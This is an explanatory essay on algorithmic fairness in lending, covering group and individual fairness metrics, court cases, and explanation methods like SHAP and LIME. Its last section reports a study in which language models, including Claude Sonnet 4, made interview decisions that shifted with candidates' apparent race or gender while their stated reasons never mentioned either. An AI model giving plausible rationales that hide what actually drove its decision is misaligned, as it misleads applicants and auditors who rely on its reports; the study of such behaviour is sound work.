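Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call equalized odds "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint statistics of outcome, group and decision. An auditor can check it without knowing anyone's income or how the model works. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, the auditor needs only eight numbers, such as the counts of approved and declined applicants in the opening section's table.

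Forty people in group B would repay, and the lender declined four of them, including the applicant. If it had approved the applicant and declined one of the other 36 instead, all eight counts would be the same. There are 91,390 ways to choose which four of the 40 to decline, and all give the same statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The applicant is declined in 9,139 of them.

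These possibilities can differ morally. The four people might be those with the least evidence that they could repay. Or a loan officer with a grudge against the applicant might have refused her and approved somebody with a weaker record. She has a much better complaint in the second case, but the metrics are the same in both.

Some metrics use more information, which reduces the number of possible exchanges. Calibration depends on scores, so the exchange must include scores as well as decisions. For conditional statistical parity, the two people must also share whatever characteristic the auditor accepts as legitimate. An exchange is still possible as long as any category contains two people with different results.

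Adding every recorded feature to the table would not solve the problem either. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios that seem to call for different judgements about fairness but produce the same data. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) points out that no criterion based only on the observed data can distinguish them.

Changing the lender's decisions to satisfy a metric it fails might not help the applicant either. The lender could equalise its approval rates by refusing 14 more people in group A, and she would still have no loan.

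### Smaller and smaller groups

An auditor can try to get closer to the individual by using smaller groups, such as by grouping people by state as well as race. Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, show why this can be worthwhile. They trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then gave each racial group its own threshold so that the model would recognise high earners about equally well in every group. This reduced the differences between groups nationally but made some worse within states. In Connecticut, for example, the model favoured Asian people before the correction and disadvantaged them afterwards.

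Ruggieri and colleagues call this Yule's effect, after the statistician Udny Yule, who warned in 1903 that two things can be unrelated in a population and still be related within parts of it. Correcting the model separately for five clusters of states reduced the average gap to 0.105, compared with 0.119 for the national correction and 0.258 for no correction.

But smaller groups make the rates less certain. The table shows the approximate 95% confidence interval for the lender's 14-point gap in approval rates at different sample sizes, assuming the rates stay the same.

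| Applicants per group | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 to 15 points |
| 1,000 | 10 to 18 points |
| 100 | 0 to 28 points |
| 10 | −29 to 57 points |

With ten people per group, the data are compatible with a large advantage for either group. With one person per group, the gap can only be 0 or 100 points. With no change in the lender's behaviour, an auditor who picked one applicant at random from each group would find no gap about 50% of the time, a 100-point gap in favour of A 32% of the time and a 100-point gap in favour of B 18% of the time.

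Hardt and colleagues leave out sampling error because large samples give very accurate estimates of the eight numbers. That is reasonable for a national lender's full records, but not for the small groups that would be most informative about one applicant.

### Comparing the applicant with somebody else

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed it because statistical parity can hold while a system treats particular people badly. In one example, the most talented members of a minority study science and engineering, while the most talented members of the majority study finance. An organisation that looks for talent only among finance students could select equal shares of both groups and still miss the minority's best candidates.

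Their condition for any two people x and y is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) gives the probability of each decision for person x, and D measures how much the probabilities differ between the two people. The distance d measures how different the people are for the task, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If d is 0.2 and one person has a 90% chance of a loan, the other must have at least a 70% chance.

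A fixed threshold easily breaks this rule. An applicant who scores 0.66 has no chance of approval, while one who scores 0.70 is certain to get it. Their probabilities of approval differ by 1, so the lender breaks the rule unless it can justify treating the two applicants as completely different. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow decisions to involve chance, so that the probability of approval can rise gradually with the score.

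The declined applicant can't check this condition from her own case alone, because she also needs another applicant's case and a value for d. *The Fairness Field Guide* adds that the method compares only similar people, so it offers little to someone who resembles nobody else. Dwork and colleagues admit that finding a suitable d is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want d to be public and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it.

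Once people agree on d, however, a group metric can provide some information about individuals. Suppose 60% of applicants in A and 40% in B are strong, the rest are weak, and d between a strong and a weak applicant is 0.5. To give B the same mix as A, 20% of its members would have to move a distance of 0.5. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in approval rates their condition allows is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A true gap of 14 points would therefore prove that the lender had treated at least one pair of people too differently. It would not show which pair, or whether the declined applicant was part of it.

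Eva thinks researchers should give up on d and that group criteria can diagnose bias at least as well without it. If an algorithm learns d from data, somebody has to make sure that algorithm is fair too. Equally accurate models may disagree about who is similar, and human judges may have the prejudices the test is supposed to detect. Groups are easier to compare because they have base rates. Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates, which would be 20 points for the lender.

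In his hardest case, a lender deliberately gives good scores to weak applicants from B and bad scores to strong ones, to create a poor record for the group. The average score doesn't change, so base rate tracking doesn't detect the practice. Eva replies that other group criteria would detect it if it were common, and the lender's table supports him. Suppose the lender instead declines ten approved people in B who would repay and approves ten declined people in B who would default. Its approval rate for B is still 48%, but its true positive rate falls from 90% to 65% and its false positive rate rises from 20% to 37%.

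This works because the exchange is between people with different outcomes. Error rates don't change when both people would repay, as in the exchange between the applicant and one of the 36 whom the lender approved. Eva also accepts that a strong applicant who loses her score to a weak one suffers some kind of unfairness, even if her group doesn't. He may be right that group criteria are the better tool for finding a biased algorithm, but whether an algorithm is biased is a different question from whether it wronged a particular applicant.

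In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) argues that individual and group fairness measures don't conflict in principle. He imagines a college that believes adversity lowers one group's admissions test scores by an average of 100 points. The college could act on this belief through group fairness, by requiring equal admission rates, or through individual fairness, by treating a score of 1500 from that group as similar to 1600 from the other. Both methods rest on the same judgement about what is unfair.

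Binns also denies that individual fairness treats people as individuals, because everyone with the same features still gets the same result. He contrasts individual fairness with individual justice (*Einzelfallgerechtigkeit* in German law), which requires someone to consider a case on its own, including facts the system never recorded. If Binns is right, the declined applicant shouldn't expect that consideration from either kind of measure.

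### Comparing the applicant with herself

Counterfactual fairness asks whether a person would have received the same decision if she had belonged to another group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, introduced the definition. For the declined applicant, who has features x and belongs to B, it requires

P(D(G←B) = 1 | x, B) = P(D(G←A) = 1 | x, B)

D(G←A) is the decision she would have received if she had been in group A. Both sides of the equation concern an applicant with her actual features and group, so the comparison doesn't involve anyone else's approval rate.

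Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how group membership affects a person's other features. Suppose discrimination lowers the income of everyone in B by $10,000, the applicant earns $50,000, and the lender's score is 0.36 plus 0.006 for every $1,000 of income. Her score is therefore 0.66. The calculation has three steps:

1. Use her actual income to work out what the model doesn't observe directly. Without the discrimination, she would earn $60,000.
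2. Change her group from B to A in the model.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on her group. Her income becomes $60,000 and her score 0.72, so the lender approves her.

By this standard, the refusal was unfair. A swap test, which runs the same case twice with only one attribute changed, would not have detected this, because it would have changed her group but left her income at $50,000 and her score at 0.66. Kusner and colleagues define counterfactual fairness by holding constant only the attributes that group membership doesn't affect, although *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes it as holding all other attributes constant.

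The result depends on the causal model. If the income difference had a cause unrelated to group membership, the applicant would earn $50,000 in either group and the refusal would be counterfactually fair. The lender's data could look the same in both situations. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the causal model's equations is a strong assumption.

Scholars also disagree about whether the question makes sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think that race and sex consist partly of the social differences that accompany them. If lower income is part of what it means to belong to a racial group in a particular society, then nobody can say what the same applicant would be like with only her race changed.

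Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness is a group metric. He reports that every algorithm that satisfies it also satisfies statistical parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies statistical parity needs only a trivial modification to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), who helped develop the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that different causal models can fit the same data. For any algorithm that satisfies statistical parity, someone could therefore describe a causal model that fits the data but under which the algorithm is not counterfactually fair. Silva has the better argument here, because if an algorithm needs even a slight modification, knowing that it satisfies statistical parity isn't enough to know how it would have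 treated a particular applicant had they belonged to another group.

Researchers can turn counterfactual fairness into a rate by measuring the share of people whose decisions would change. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* calls this rate the Unfairness Score. But it can't be used to judge a single case. An applicant who knows only that 5% of decisions would change can't tell whether hers is one of them.

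### Does one person have a risk of her own?

The applicant's score of 0.66 is itself a group rate, calculated for everyone with her features, and she belongs to many other groups too. In the earlier example, 65% of all applicants with short credit histories repaid, compared with 80% of those in group B. A group B applicant with a short credit history could reasonably ask which figure applies to her.

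Philosophers call this the reference class problem, which goes back to John Venn in the nineteenth century. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses it to criticise a common defence of calibration, that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone, whatever their group. Hu objects that a score can be calibrated by race and still be wrong for people of a certain age or from a certain town. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. For example, people who score 0.66 and then repay form a group whose repayment rate is 100%, not 66%.

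Hu argues that even a claim about what a score means on average assumes that race, for example, is the right way to group people when interpreting a particular person's score, and that defenders of calibration have not explained why it is. This objection is more specific than the usual warning that an average may not fit every individual.

This weakens any complaint that the lender ignored the applicant's "true" risk, because she may not have one, or at least not one that anybody can identify without choosing a reference class. Group metrics still can't judge her case, because they require rates from two groups. Some complaints don't depend on her risk, such as that the lender confused her with another customer or refused her because of her sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between what people are due in comparison with others and what they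 are due regardless of how others fare. A person can complain about a mistake in her own file without knowing anything about other applicants.

### Unequal rates without unfair treatment

Equal rates don't prove that a system treated everyone fairly, and Hedden's main example suggests that unequal rates don't prove that it treated anyone unfairly. Forty people each receive a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then go at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses each label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In the simplest case, coins with a given label land heads at exactly the labeled rate.

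| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 coins at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 coins at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 9/10 | 6/10 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| Heads among those predicted | 9/12 | 6/10 |

The algorithm fails statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive parity even though the base rates are equal. Its predictions are more accurate in room A because the coins there are easier to predict. The algorithm doesn't use the room and would make the same prediction for the same coin in either room, so it doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room. Calibration within groups is the only one of Hedden's eleven criteria that the algorithm can't fail in this setup.

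Hedden concludes that the other ten are not necessary for fairness, although he accepts that failing one may be evidence of unfairness. A reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that his reasoning doesn't apply to most current automated decision systems, and that the criteria might be necessary for some of them. Rooms also differ from races in that nobody has a history of oppression because of their room, and the room doesn't affect the coin. Hedden admits this but points out that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary.

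*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) agrees with Hedden about the rooms and explains the result by noting that the room has no causal effect on the prediction. The paper also describes the opposite case, in which a biased jury produces equal error rates. The jury convicts Black defendants more readily than white ones, but prosecutors also bring weaker cases against Black defendants.

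Suppose a jury convicts 20 of 100 innocent white defendants who face fairly strong evidence, and 40 of 100 innocent Black defendants who face equally strong evidence. Prosecutors also charge another 100 innocent Black people on very weak evidence, and the jury acquits them all. The false conviction rate is 20% for both races, but on the same fairly strong evidence, the jury is twice as likely to convict an innocent Black defendant than an innocent white one.

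Di Bello and colleagues propose a principle called causal equal protection, which requires

P(C = 1 | do(G = A), do(Y = 0)) = P(C = 1 | do(G = B), do(Y = 0))

C = 1 means a conviction, and Y = 0 means the defendant is innocent. Without "do", the principle would be the ordinary requirement of equal false positive rates. "Do" means setting a value in a causal model instead of selecting people who already have it. In the rooms example, changing someone's room has no effect, so the algorithm satisfies the principle. For defendants already on trial, changing race changes how the jury responds to the same evidence, so the jury violates the principle. This conclusion could change if the model also included the prosecutors' choice of cases, because the principle adds up the effects along different causal paths, and two biases can cancel each other out.

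Even a correct causal model may not settle an individual case. In the invented example, the jury convicted 40 innocent Black defendants on fairly strong evidence, and it would have convicted about 20 of them if they had been white. If the jury's bias only ever adds convictions, about half of the 40 were convicted because of their race, but we can't tell from the rates which ones.

### Two Supreme Court cases

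US courts have considered whether equal group results defeat an individual's claim and whether unequal results prove one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), four Black employees of a state agency lost the chance of permanent promotion because they failed a written test. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68, which fails the four-fifths rule. But the state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates, or 23%, and 35 of the 259 white candidates, or 14%. The state argued that this final result, which favoured Black candidates, was a complete defence.

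The Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects individual employees, so an employer can't justify discrimination against some of them by treating other members of their group well. Justice Lewis Powell objected, correctly, that the employees' own claim relied on group statistics, namely the pass rates. Under the ruling, fair results for a group don't defeat its members' claims, but the four employees still had to compare groups to challenge the test.

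In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court considered whether a group disparity could prove an individual claim. A Georgia court had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. His lawyers presented a study led by the law professor David Baldus, which covered more than 2,000 murder cases. Defendants received death sentences in 11% of cases with white victims and 1% of cases with Black victims. After the researchers accounted for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

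The Court assumed that the study was valid and still ruled against McCleskey, again by five votes to four. This time Powell wrote for the majority. He held that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and that the study was not enough to show this.

Brennan dissented, pointing out that among defendants whose cases were about as serious as McCleskey's, 20 of every 34 sentenced to death for killing a white person would not have received that sentence if the victim had been Black. That is 59%, so if the study had accounted for everything relevant, race probably made the difference in McCleskey's case. But this probability comes from a reference class, as in the jury example, so it can't show whether he was one of the 20 or one of the other 14. Brennan thought the risk alone made the sentence unacceptable, while Powell required evidence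 about the particular decision.

Powell also explained why courts accept statistics more readily in cases about hiring or jury selection. Those decisions involve fewer factors and fewer decision-makers, whereas a different jury decides each capital case. A lender that uses one model for everybody is more like an employer than like Georgia's juries, so a gap in its approval rates would be better evidence of how it generally treats applicants. The declined applicant would still need information about her own decision to show what happened in her case, and the lender's letter may be her only source.

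## What a single explanation contains

The declined applicant's letter lists reasons, but the lender could have explained its decision in other ways. The table shows four common kinds of explanation for the decision, with invented details.

| Kind | What she might receive |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | No missed payments +0.22, steady income +0.12, short credit history −0.10, high debt −0.07, postcode −0.01 |
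| Counterfactual | "With an income of $57,000 instead of $50,000, we would have approved your application." |
| Main reasons | Short credit history; high debt relative to income |
| Rationale written by a language model | "You have a good payment record, but your short credit history makes it hard to judge how you would manage a new loan." |

### How SHAP divides up a decision

A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known attribution method, which is based on Shapley values. In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. SHAP treats the features as the players and divides among them the difference between one person's result and the average result.

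If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average is 0.55, because the lender approves 110 of its 200 applicants. The declined applicant's attributions must therefore add up to 0 − 0.55 = −0.55. In this simplified example, the only features are her postcode and "income", which covers all her financial details. SHAP copies some of her details into all 200 applicants' files and runs the lender's system on the results.

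| Details copied from her file | Approvals out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 110 (55%) |
| Postcode | 94 (47%) |
| Income | 4 (2%) |
| Both | 0 (0%) |

Copying her postcode first lowers the approval rate by 8 points, and adding her income lowers it by another 47. In the opposite order, income lowers it by 53 points and postcode by another 2. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, so income gets −0.50 and postcode gets −0.05.

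With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here φⱼ is the attribution of feature j, M is the number of features, and v(S) is the average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software often estimates the attributions from a sample.

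Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to write an output as a sum of feature effects while satisfying three properties: the attributions add up exactly to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen v, and that choice can change the attributions.

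### Compared with what?

The attributions in the first table add up to +0.16, although the lender refused the applicant, because they explain her score and not the decision. If the scores are accurate, they average 0.50 across all 200 applicants, half of whom would repay, so her score of 0.66 is 0.16 above the average. The 110 approved applicants include 90 who would repay, so their average is 0.82, and her score is 0.16 below it. Neither difference measures how far her score is from the threshold of 0.70, which decided her case.

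Attributions also depend on how the method fills in the features it doesn't copy from the applicant. The calculation above combined the applicant's postcode with everybody's income, including incomes that perhaps nobody in her postcode has. The alternative is to average only over real people who share her postcode. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the second way, but they suggest treating the features as independent to simplify the calculation, which gives the first. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent.

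Suppose the lender's system ignored postcodes, but approved only 45% of people in an applicant's postcode because incomes there are lower. If the second method considers her postcode first, the expected approval rate falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and her income then lowers it to zero. If it considers her income first, income accounts for the whole drop. The averages are again −0.50 for income and −0.05 for postcode. If she suspected discrimination, she couldn't tell from these two numbers alone whether the lender had used her postcode at all.

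Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' feature rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on assumptions and that researchers should report those assumptions. A lender that sends out attributions should do the same, or at least state which output it explained and what it compared the applicant with.

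### LIME's local approximation

LIME is an older method, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and describes how a system behaves near one case. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, often thousands.
2. Run each copy through the system and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02.
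4. Fit a simple linear model with only a few features to the weighted results, and report its coefficients.

For the declined applicant, LIME might estimate that each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.006 to her score. The same increase might make no difference to the score of somebody who defaulted last year. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for one case without mattering much overall, and vice versa.

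Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the model does. LIME's fidelity is limited because a straight line may fit the model badly even close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies of the case and showing it to the user. Unlike SHAP's attributions, LIME's coefficients don't have to add up exactly to the model's output.

### Counterfactuals, main reasons and written rationales

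A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have been offered a loan with an income of £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

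In the simplified formula from the previous section, the declined applicant's score is 0.36 plus 0.006 for every $1,000 of income. An income of $57,000 would give her 0.702, just above the threshold. Unlike counterfactual fairness, a counterfactual explanation needs no causal model, because it changes some inputs and holds the others constant. That makes it easier to produce but less reliable as advice. For example, if the lender uses debt relative to income, holding that ratio constant while her income rises assumes that she borrows more.

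There are usually several true counterfactuals. The applicant might also have got the loan with less debt or a longer credit history. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal as the "closest possible world", the one with the smallest change, but think several different counterfactuals are often more helpful. Someone still has to decide how to compare a year of credit history with $1,000 of income, and which changes are realistic. In the SHAP calculation, the lender's system approved four of the 200 files that had her income and somebody else's postcode, so "We would have approved you at a different address" is true for a few addresses. A lender could leave that out and mention only income.

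A lender can produce a list of main reasons by sorting the attributions and translating the most negative into standard phrases. The list contains no numbers, so the applicant can't tell how close she came to approval or how much each reason mattered. Her lender gave only the top two reasons, which left out the third, her postcode.

A language model's rationale is free text that describes either its own decision or, at the lender's request, another system's. In either case, nothing guarantees that the text matches the calculation behind the decision. The model can write a plausible reason for a refusal without any information about how the lender reached it.

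Counterfactuals are the easiest to check, because an auditor can enter an income of $57,000 and see whether the system approves the loan. With SHAP, an auditor can check that the attributions add up to the correct total, but the individual attributions can still be wrong. An auditor has to turn a written rationale into specific claims before testing it. For the sample rationale in the table, the auditor could lengthen the credit history and run the case again. All these checks require access to the lender's system, which the applicant doesn't have.

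### Who is entitled to an explanation

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal, although a lender may first send a notice telling them that they can ask for those reasons. The April 2026 change to Regulation B concerned disparate impact, not the duty to give reasons.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It also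 suggested that it might be enough to describe how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for people affected by decisions based on certain "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit scoring. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

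It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general starting date. But an amendment published in July, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk classification rules for these systems until December 2, 2027, without postponing Article 86 itself. A lender could argue that the article doesn't apply to any system until the classification takes effect. An applicant could reply that legislators changed many other dates but not this one.

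None of these laws requires a lender to tell a refused applicant how often it approves people in each group.

### From explanations to rates

Most group metrics require each person's group, decision and outcome, but an explanation contains weights, an income that would have changed the decision, or a paragraph of text. Even if an auditor collected a letter for each of the 200 applicants, she couldn't calculate equalized odds from them, because no letter records whether its recipient would have repaid. A single letter also covers only one group, so she couldn't use it to compare groups.

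An auditor can still calculate rates from many explanations, but only after choosing what to count. She could compare how often each group's refusal letters mention a short credit history, or how much extra income each group's counterfactuals require on average. These two numbers measure different things, and neither is statistical parity or equalized odds.

In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2019) measured the attributions of the protected attribute itself. They trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a risk-assessment program used by courts, and computed SHAP values for race. The average size of these values was 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they assigned race at random. They treat an average close to zero as equivalent to statistical parity.

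A model can disadvantage a group without using group membership as an input, so checking an explanation for attribution to group membership is not equivalent to checking for unequal outcomes between groups. If a lender's system never receives the applicant's group, that feature has no attribution. The lender would pass the attribution check even if it approved 62% of group A and 48% of group B.

Two people can also receive the same decision but different attributions. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagine two loan applicants who are identical except for their protected group. The lender approves both, but one explanation shows a larger penalty for debt and the other a larger reward for income. They call this procedural bias. But if the system didn't use group membership, SHAP would give both applicants the same attributions as long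 as it compared them with the same people. A difference therefore means either that the system uses group membership or that the explanation method treats the two cases differently.

### Dividing the approval gap between features

One choice of what to count has an exact link to statistical parity. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, part of the software's documentation, describes the method. SHAP attributions add up to the output minus the average output, so for each applicant i

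decisionᵢ = 0.55 + Σⱼ φⱼ(i)

where the decision is 1 or 0 and φⱼ(i) is the attribution of feature j for that applicant. Averaging both sides over everyone in group A gives

approval rate in A = 0.55 + Σⱼ (mean of φⱼ in A)

The same equation holds for group B. Subtracting one from the other removes the 0.55 and leaves

gap in approval rates = Σⱼ [ (mean of φⱼ in A) − (mean of φⱼ in B) ]

The statistical parity gap therefore equals the difference in average attribution between the groups, summed over all features. The table applies this to the lender, using the approval rates from the opening section and invented attributions.

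| | Average in A | Average in B | Difference | Declined applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval rate | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Income | +0.03 | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.50 |
| Postcode | +0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Postcode accounts for 8 of the 14 points in the gap, or 57%, but only 9% of the declined applicant's attributions. Income can have a large effect on individual decisions because incomes vary widely within each group, but its positive and negative attributions mostly cancel out across a group. Postcode has a small effect on each person, but it usually helps people in A and hurts people in B, so less of its effect cancels out. An applicant who looked only at her own explanation would reasonably conclude that postcode hardly mattered, which is true of her decision but not of the gap between the groups.

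The attributions have to be for decisions, not scores. If the lender's scores are accurate, they average 0.60 in A and 0.40 in B, so attributions for scores would add up to a 20-point gap. The SHAP documentation uses a rescaled version of the score called log-odds, so its examples divide a gap in predicted risk, not in approvals. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the output, so they don't divide the gap exactly.

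The same method works for equal opportunity if the auditor averages only over people who would repay. The lender approves 90% of them in both groups, so the differences must add up to zero, but postcode could still favour A by 5 points while income favours B by 5. The SHAP documentation reports a simulation in which two errors in women's records offset each other. The model's average output showed no measurable gap between men and women, but breaking it down by feature revealed both errors.

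A feature's share of the gap doesn't predict how much the gap would shrink without that feature. If the lender removed postcodes and retrained its system, the gap might shrink by less than 8 points, because the new system could get similar information from other features. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attributions from causal effects for this reason, and warn that confusing the two is a major source of misinterpretation.

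### Using a feature and using it unfairly

An attribution describes a model. It doesn't show whether a feature's values are correct or whether it is fair to use them. The SHAP documentation illustrates this with simulated credit data in which men and women are equally likely to default. When the simulation understated women's incomes, the model predicted a higher risk for women, and the attributions traced the gap to reported income. The attributions would have looked similar if women had really earned less. A lender should correct the records in the first case and has to decide how to treat a real difference in the second, but the attributions don't show which case applies.

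Attributions can also point to an accurate feature when the error is elsewhere. In another simulation, the records omitted some of the women's defaults. This had no visible effect until the model received a score for purchases of "Brand X", which was correlated with sex. The model then used the purchases to reproduce the error in the default records, so the gap was attributed to purchases even though the purchase data were correct. When the simulation also gave the model each person's sex, the attribution for that part of the gap moved from purchases to sex. This suggested that the fault was in the default records, not the purchase data.

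*From Explaining to Diagnosing*, by Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, says that an explanation reveals bias if it shows that a system relies on a protected attribute or a proxy, and this reliance has no legal or ethical justification. The explanation can provide evidence of the reliance, but somebody has to judge whether it is justified. The paper adds that engineers can correct bias from distorted data within the system, while correcting bias from accurate data about an unjust society requires social or political change.

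One example is an algorithm designed for Austria's public employment service, which divided job seekers into those with high, medium and low chances of finding work. Being a woman, caring for relatives and not being an EU citizen each counted against a job seeker. Only people with medium chances received support. A woman could therefore lose support if the negative weight for women moved her from medium to low, or gain it if the weight moved her from high to medium. The attribution for her gender would be negative in both cases.

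One explanation is sometimes enough to expose a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to distinguish online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new examples from the same collection. LIME's explanation of one post showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. No group comparison was necessary because there was no good reason to use these words, but a proxy such as a postcode is harder to judge.

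## Explanations that look fair when the system is not

LIME exposed the faulty program for sorting online posts by listing the words the program relied on. But when a language model explains its own decision, it may leave out something that changed the result. A reader who has only that explanation can't notice the omission. Researchers look for such omissions by changing one detail of the case and giving it to the model again.

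### Two answers to one résumé

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on 111 résumés from IT workers, changing only the names and pronouns to suggest Black or white, male or female candidates. The prompts warned the models not to discriminate. When the prompts were short and simple, the models treated the groups almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the warnings still in place, interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from the company's description made little difference.

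In some of these tests, the models had to give reasons. Where such a test produced a statistically significant gap, Karvonen and Marks checked the reasons for mentions of race or gender, using both a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found none.

They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, in a test where it chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 of the résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned either. One of these résumés described an electrical engineer with a military background and about 20 years in IT. The model offered "Tamika Williams" an interview because the core IT skills were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker" partly because he had no experience at a modern technology company. In both answers, it noted the military career and the résumé's unpolished presentation.

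Either explanation is reasonable by itself, since a recruiter could honestly take either view of a military career. Only someone who sees both answers can spot the problem, and a real applicant would see just one. Still, 63 cases are too few to prove that the model's explanations never mention its use of race or gender. If they mentioned it in 4% of such cases, there would be about an 8% chance of finding no example among 63.

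Karvonen and Marks suggest that explanations may be more reliable for hard problems, where a model needs to reason in writing to reach an answer. Screening a résumé is easy by comparison, so a model can decide first and find suitable reasons afterwards.

They also have evidence from inside the models. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to locate race within the model. While the model processed a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two averages, and they did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, which suggests that the models' representations of race and gender were producing them. The method requires access to a model's internals, so they used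 it on four open models and not on the commercial ones whose reasons they had searched.

### Counting the flips

Karvonen and Marks repeated a swap test on many résumés. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes such matched tests as the gold standard for causal claims about discrimination, because the comparison is part of the design. The tests also take a lot of work, because an auditor needs dozens of matched résumés for each type of job and has to repeat the process whenever the developer retrains the model.

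Most pairs get the same decision twice. The informative pairs are the flips, in which one version succeeds and the other fails. Let b be the number of flips that favour one version and c the number that favour the other. If the attribute has no systematic effect, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures how far apart they are:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the attribute has no effect, a result above 3.84 is unlikely, with a probability of about 5%.

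| Flips one way (b) | Flips the other way (c) | χ² | Above 3.84? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 3.2 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 4.2 | Yes |
| 60 | 40 | 3.6 | No |
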